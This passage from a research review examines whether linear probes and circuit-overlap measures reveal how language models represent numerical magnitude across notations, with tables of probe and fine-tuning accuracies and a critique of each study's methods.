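A probe can also find information that seems missing from the model's answers. Yuchi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the right choice from a model's hidden state at the end of the question. They compared its output with seven models' own answers to their mixed-notation questions. The last two columns below give the accuracy of the models' own answers after two kinds of fine-tuning (further training on the task).

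| Model | Model's answers | Classifier | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
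| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

The models answered 50 to 70 percent of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50, while every classifier was above 93 percent. The prompts explain part of the gap. The models' prompts included one worked example, which the classifiers' prompts didn't, and Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number regardless of its value. More examples improved every model's answers, with little gain after about five. All of the models could also compare two numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation. The low scores therefore understate how well the models can answer questions about numbers.

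The classifier may also overstate what the models have computed, because it can make the comparison itself. Suppose the hidden state h at the end of the question contains the log-magnitudes of both numbers, a and b, so that u·h = log₂ a and v·h = log₂ b for some vectors u and v. Then (u − v)·h equals log₂(a/b), which is positive exactly when a is larger. A classifier with the weights u − v would be perfect even if the model had never compared the numbers. Yuchi and colleagues' classifier had plenty of data from which to learn such weights, since it was trained on thousands of labelled questions in a single template.

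Pairs of nearly equal numbers provide some evidence that four of the seven models compare the numbers internally, as Yuchi and colleagues infer. When two numbers differed by less than about 15 percent, comparing the sizes decoded by the regression probes was no better than guessing, but the classifier did much better for these four models.

This is plausible, but the difference could also come from how the probes were trained. The classifier learns only which number is larger, whereas a regression probe must minimise its error over the whole range of sizes. One could check by training a second classifier on a question the prompt doesn't ask, such as whether a is more than 1.5 times b. If it did much worse near its own threshold than the original classifier does near equality, the model had probably made the comparison the prompt asked for.

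Štefánik and colleagues found an even larger gap in division. The model answered only 5.9 percent of one set of problems correctly, but for 94.4 percent of its wrong answers, a probe in at least one layer gave the correct result. However, counting a success in any layer gives the probes many chances to be right, and the probes could also be doing part of the calculation.

### Training the model and the probe together

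Yuchi and colleagues tried to close the gap by fine-tuning the models on the comparison task. Ordinary fine-tuning raised mean accuracy from 57.33 to 91.61 percent. In a second version, they trained the model and the classifier together, minimising

L = L_LM + 0.02 × L_cls

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the text of the answer and L_cls is the classifier's loss. They attached the classifier 90 percent of the way through the layers, so its loss could also reshape the layers below. Mean accuracy rose to 94.83 percent.

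The extra 3.22 points are unevenly spread across the models. About half of the total gain comes from the DeepSeek model based on Qwen, and without it the mean gain is 1.9 points. On the 1,600 test questions, Llama-2 got two more right and Llama-3.1 got ten fewer. The version with the classifier also had more settings to tune, which may have given it a small advantage.

Yuchi and colleagues see the improvement as evidence that better internal knowledge of numbers leads to better answers. But the classifier's loss also trains the model to identify the larger number, which is the same task, so the gain may come from this extra training and not from a better representation of size. Adding a loss for predicting log-magnitude, which would target size directly, didn't help. They suggest that there was little left to improve, since the probes were already very accurate on these questions.

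Giving the ordinary answer loss more weight, or adding a classifier for some unrelated property, would help separate these explanations. Yuchi and colleagues also acknowledge that they never edited the representations while a model was answering, so their results don't show how the models use them.

### Circuit overlap between formats

Another approach is to compare the parts of a model that affect its answers in each format. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in four formats, such as "44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals".

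| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

To find the circuit for a format, the researchers swapped the plus and minus signs in each problem, so that 44 + 22 became 44 − 22. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for its original answer over its answer to the swapped problem. To do this, they multiplied the change in the neuron's activation between the two versions by the preference's sensitivity to that neuron. The circuit is the 1 percent of neurons with the highest average estimates. The method uses the model's own answers, so it works even when most of them are wrong.

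Overlap is the number of neurons that two circuits share, divided by the number in at least one of them. An overlap of 0.145 means about a quarter of the neurons in the English circuit also belong to the digit circuit. For Spanish and Italian, the share is roughly one in seven or eight. Two random sets of this size would share 1 percent of their neurons.

The digit circuit also helps to predict which problems a model will solve. On problems written in words, the model's answer was almost always wrong when the circuit's neurons contributed little to it, and more often right, though still uncertain, when they contributed more. The researchers checked these estimates of the neurons' contribution by replacing their activations. The effect correlated positively with accuracy in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and the correlations were much weaker for random neurons.

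de Varda and colleagues compared this measure with two probes on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the probes on 2,000 digit problems to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The probes did well on digits, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. On problems in words, the circuit measure explained at least as much of the variation in correctness as either probe. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token did about as well as the circuit measure in English, and clearly better in Spanish and Italian.

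These probes predict success rather than magnitude, so their results don't directly measure how well a number probe transfers. The overlap is also only indirect evidence of a shared code for size, because the researchers measured it at the last token of the prompt, where neurons may represent the operation or the coming answer rather than the numbers in the question. The correlations across models could partly reflect general ability, if better models both use more of the same neurons across formats and make fewer mistakes.

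### The missing test

The most direct test would be to find a direction in one notation, edit hidden states along it in another, and check whether the answers change by the predicted amount. For example, a researcher could train a probe on ordinary numerals and use its direction to raise the base-2 log-magnitude of 5.8 × 10^2 by 1. The model should then treat the number as 1,160. Asking it to compare the edited numeral with numbers from 300 to 3,000 would show where its answer switches. A switch near 1,160 would mean the edit had its full effect, and a switch near 580 would mean it had none.

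The experiment would also need a baseline edit along a native direction, meaning one learned from scientific notation itself. Even the best direction may have a limited effect, because an edit at the exponent leaves the hidden states for 5.8 unchanged and the model can still use them at later tokens. Juan and colleagues account for this by subtracting the effect of a random subspace from both results, then dividing the transferred effect by the native one. A number study should also test an edit along a direction that tracks only digit count. If that edit worked equally well, the shared direction could encode length.

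No published study appears to have done this between ordinary and scientific notation, but several come close. Juan and colleagues moved a subspace between typed and pictured problems, which changes the medium but not the notation. Feucht and colleagues used probes trained on sums in digits to change answers about months, but only with greatly enlarged edits. Wu, Yu and colleagues intervened with English number words to steer a model's answer to an arithmetic expression written in digits. This crosses notations, but the model may have learned to link each number word to its digit without representing both on a common scale of magnitude.

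Cacioli's follow-up experiment may be the closest, although its purpose was different. The probe learned its direction from ordinary digits, and edits along that direction changed the model's judgements about phrases such as "three dozen". Larger edits had larger effects, and the effects had the expected sign. But Cacioli didn't check whether the model treated the number as larger by the intended factor, or make the same edit along a direction learned from number words. Without that comparison, it's unclear whether a shift of 2.8 percentage points is most of the achievable effect or a small part of it.
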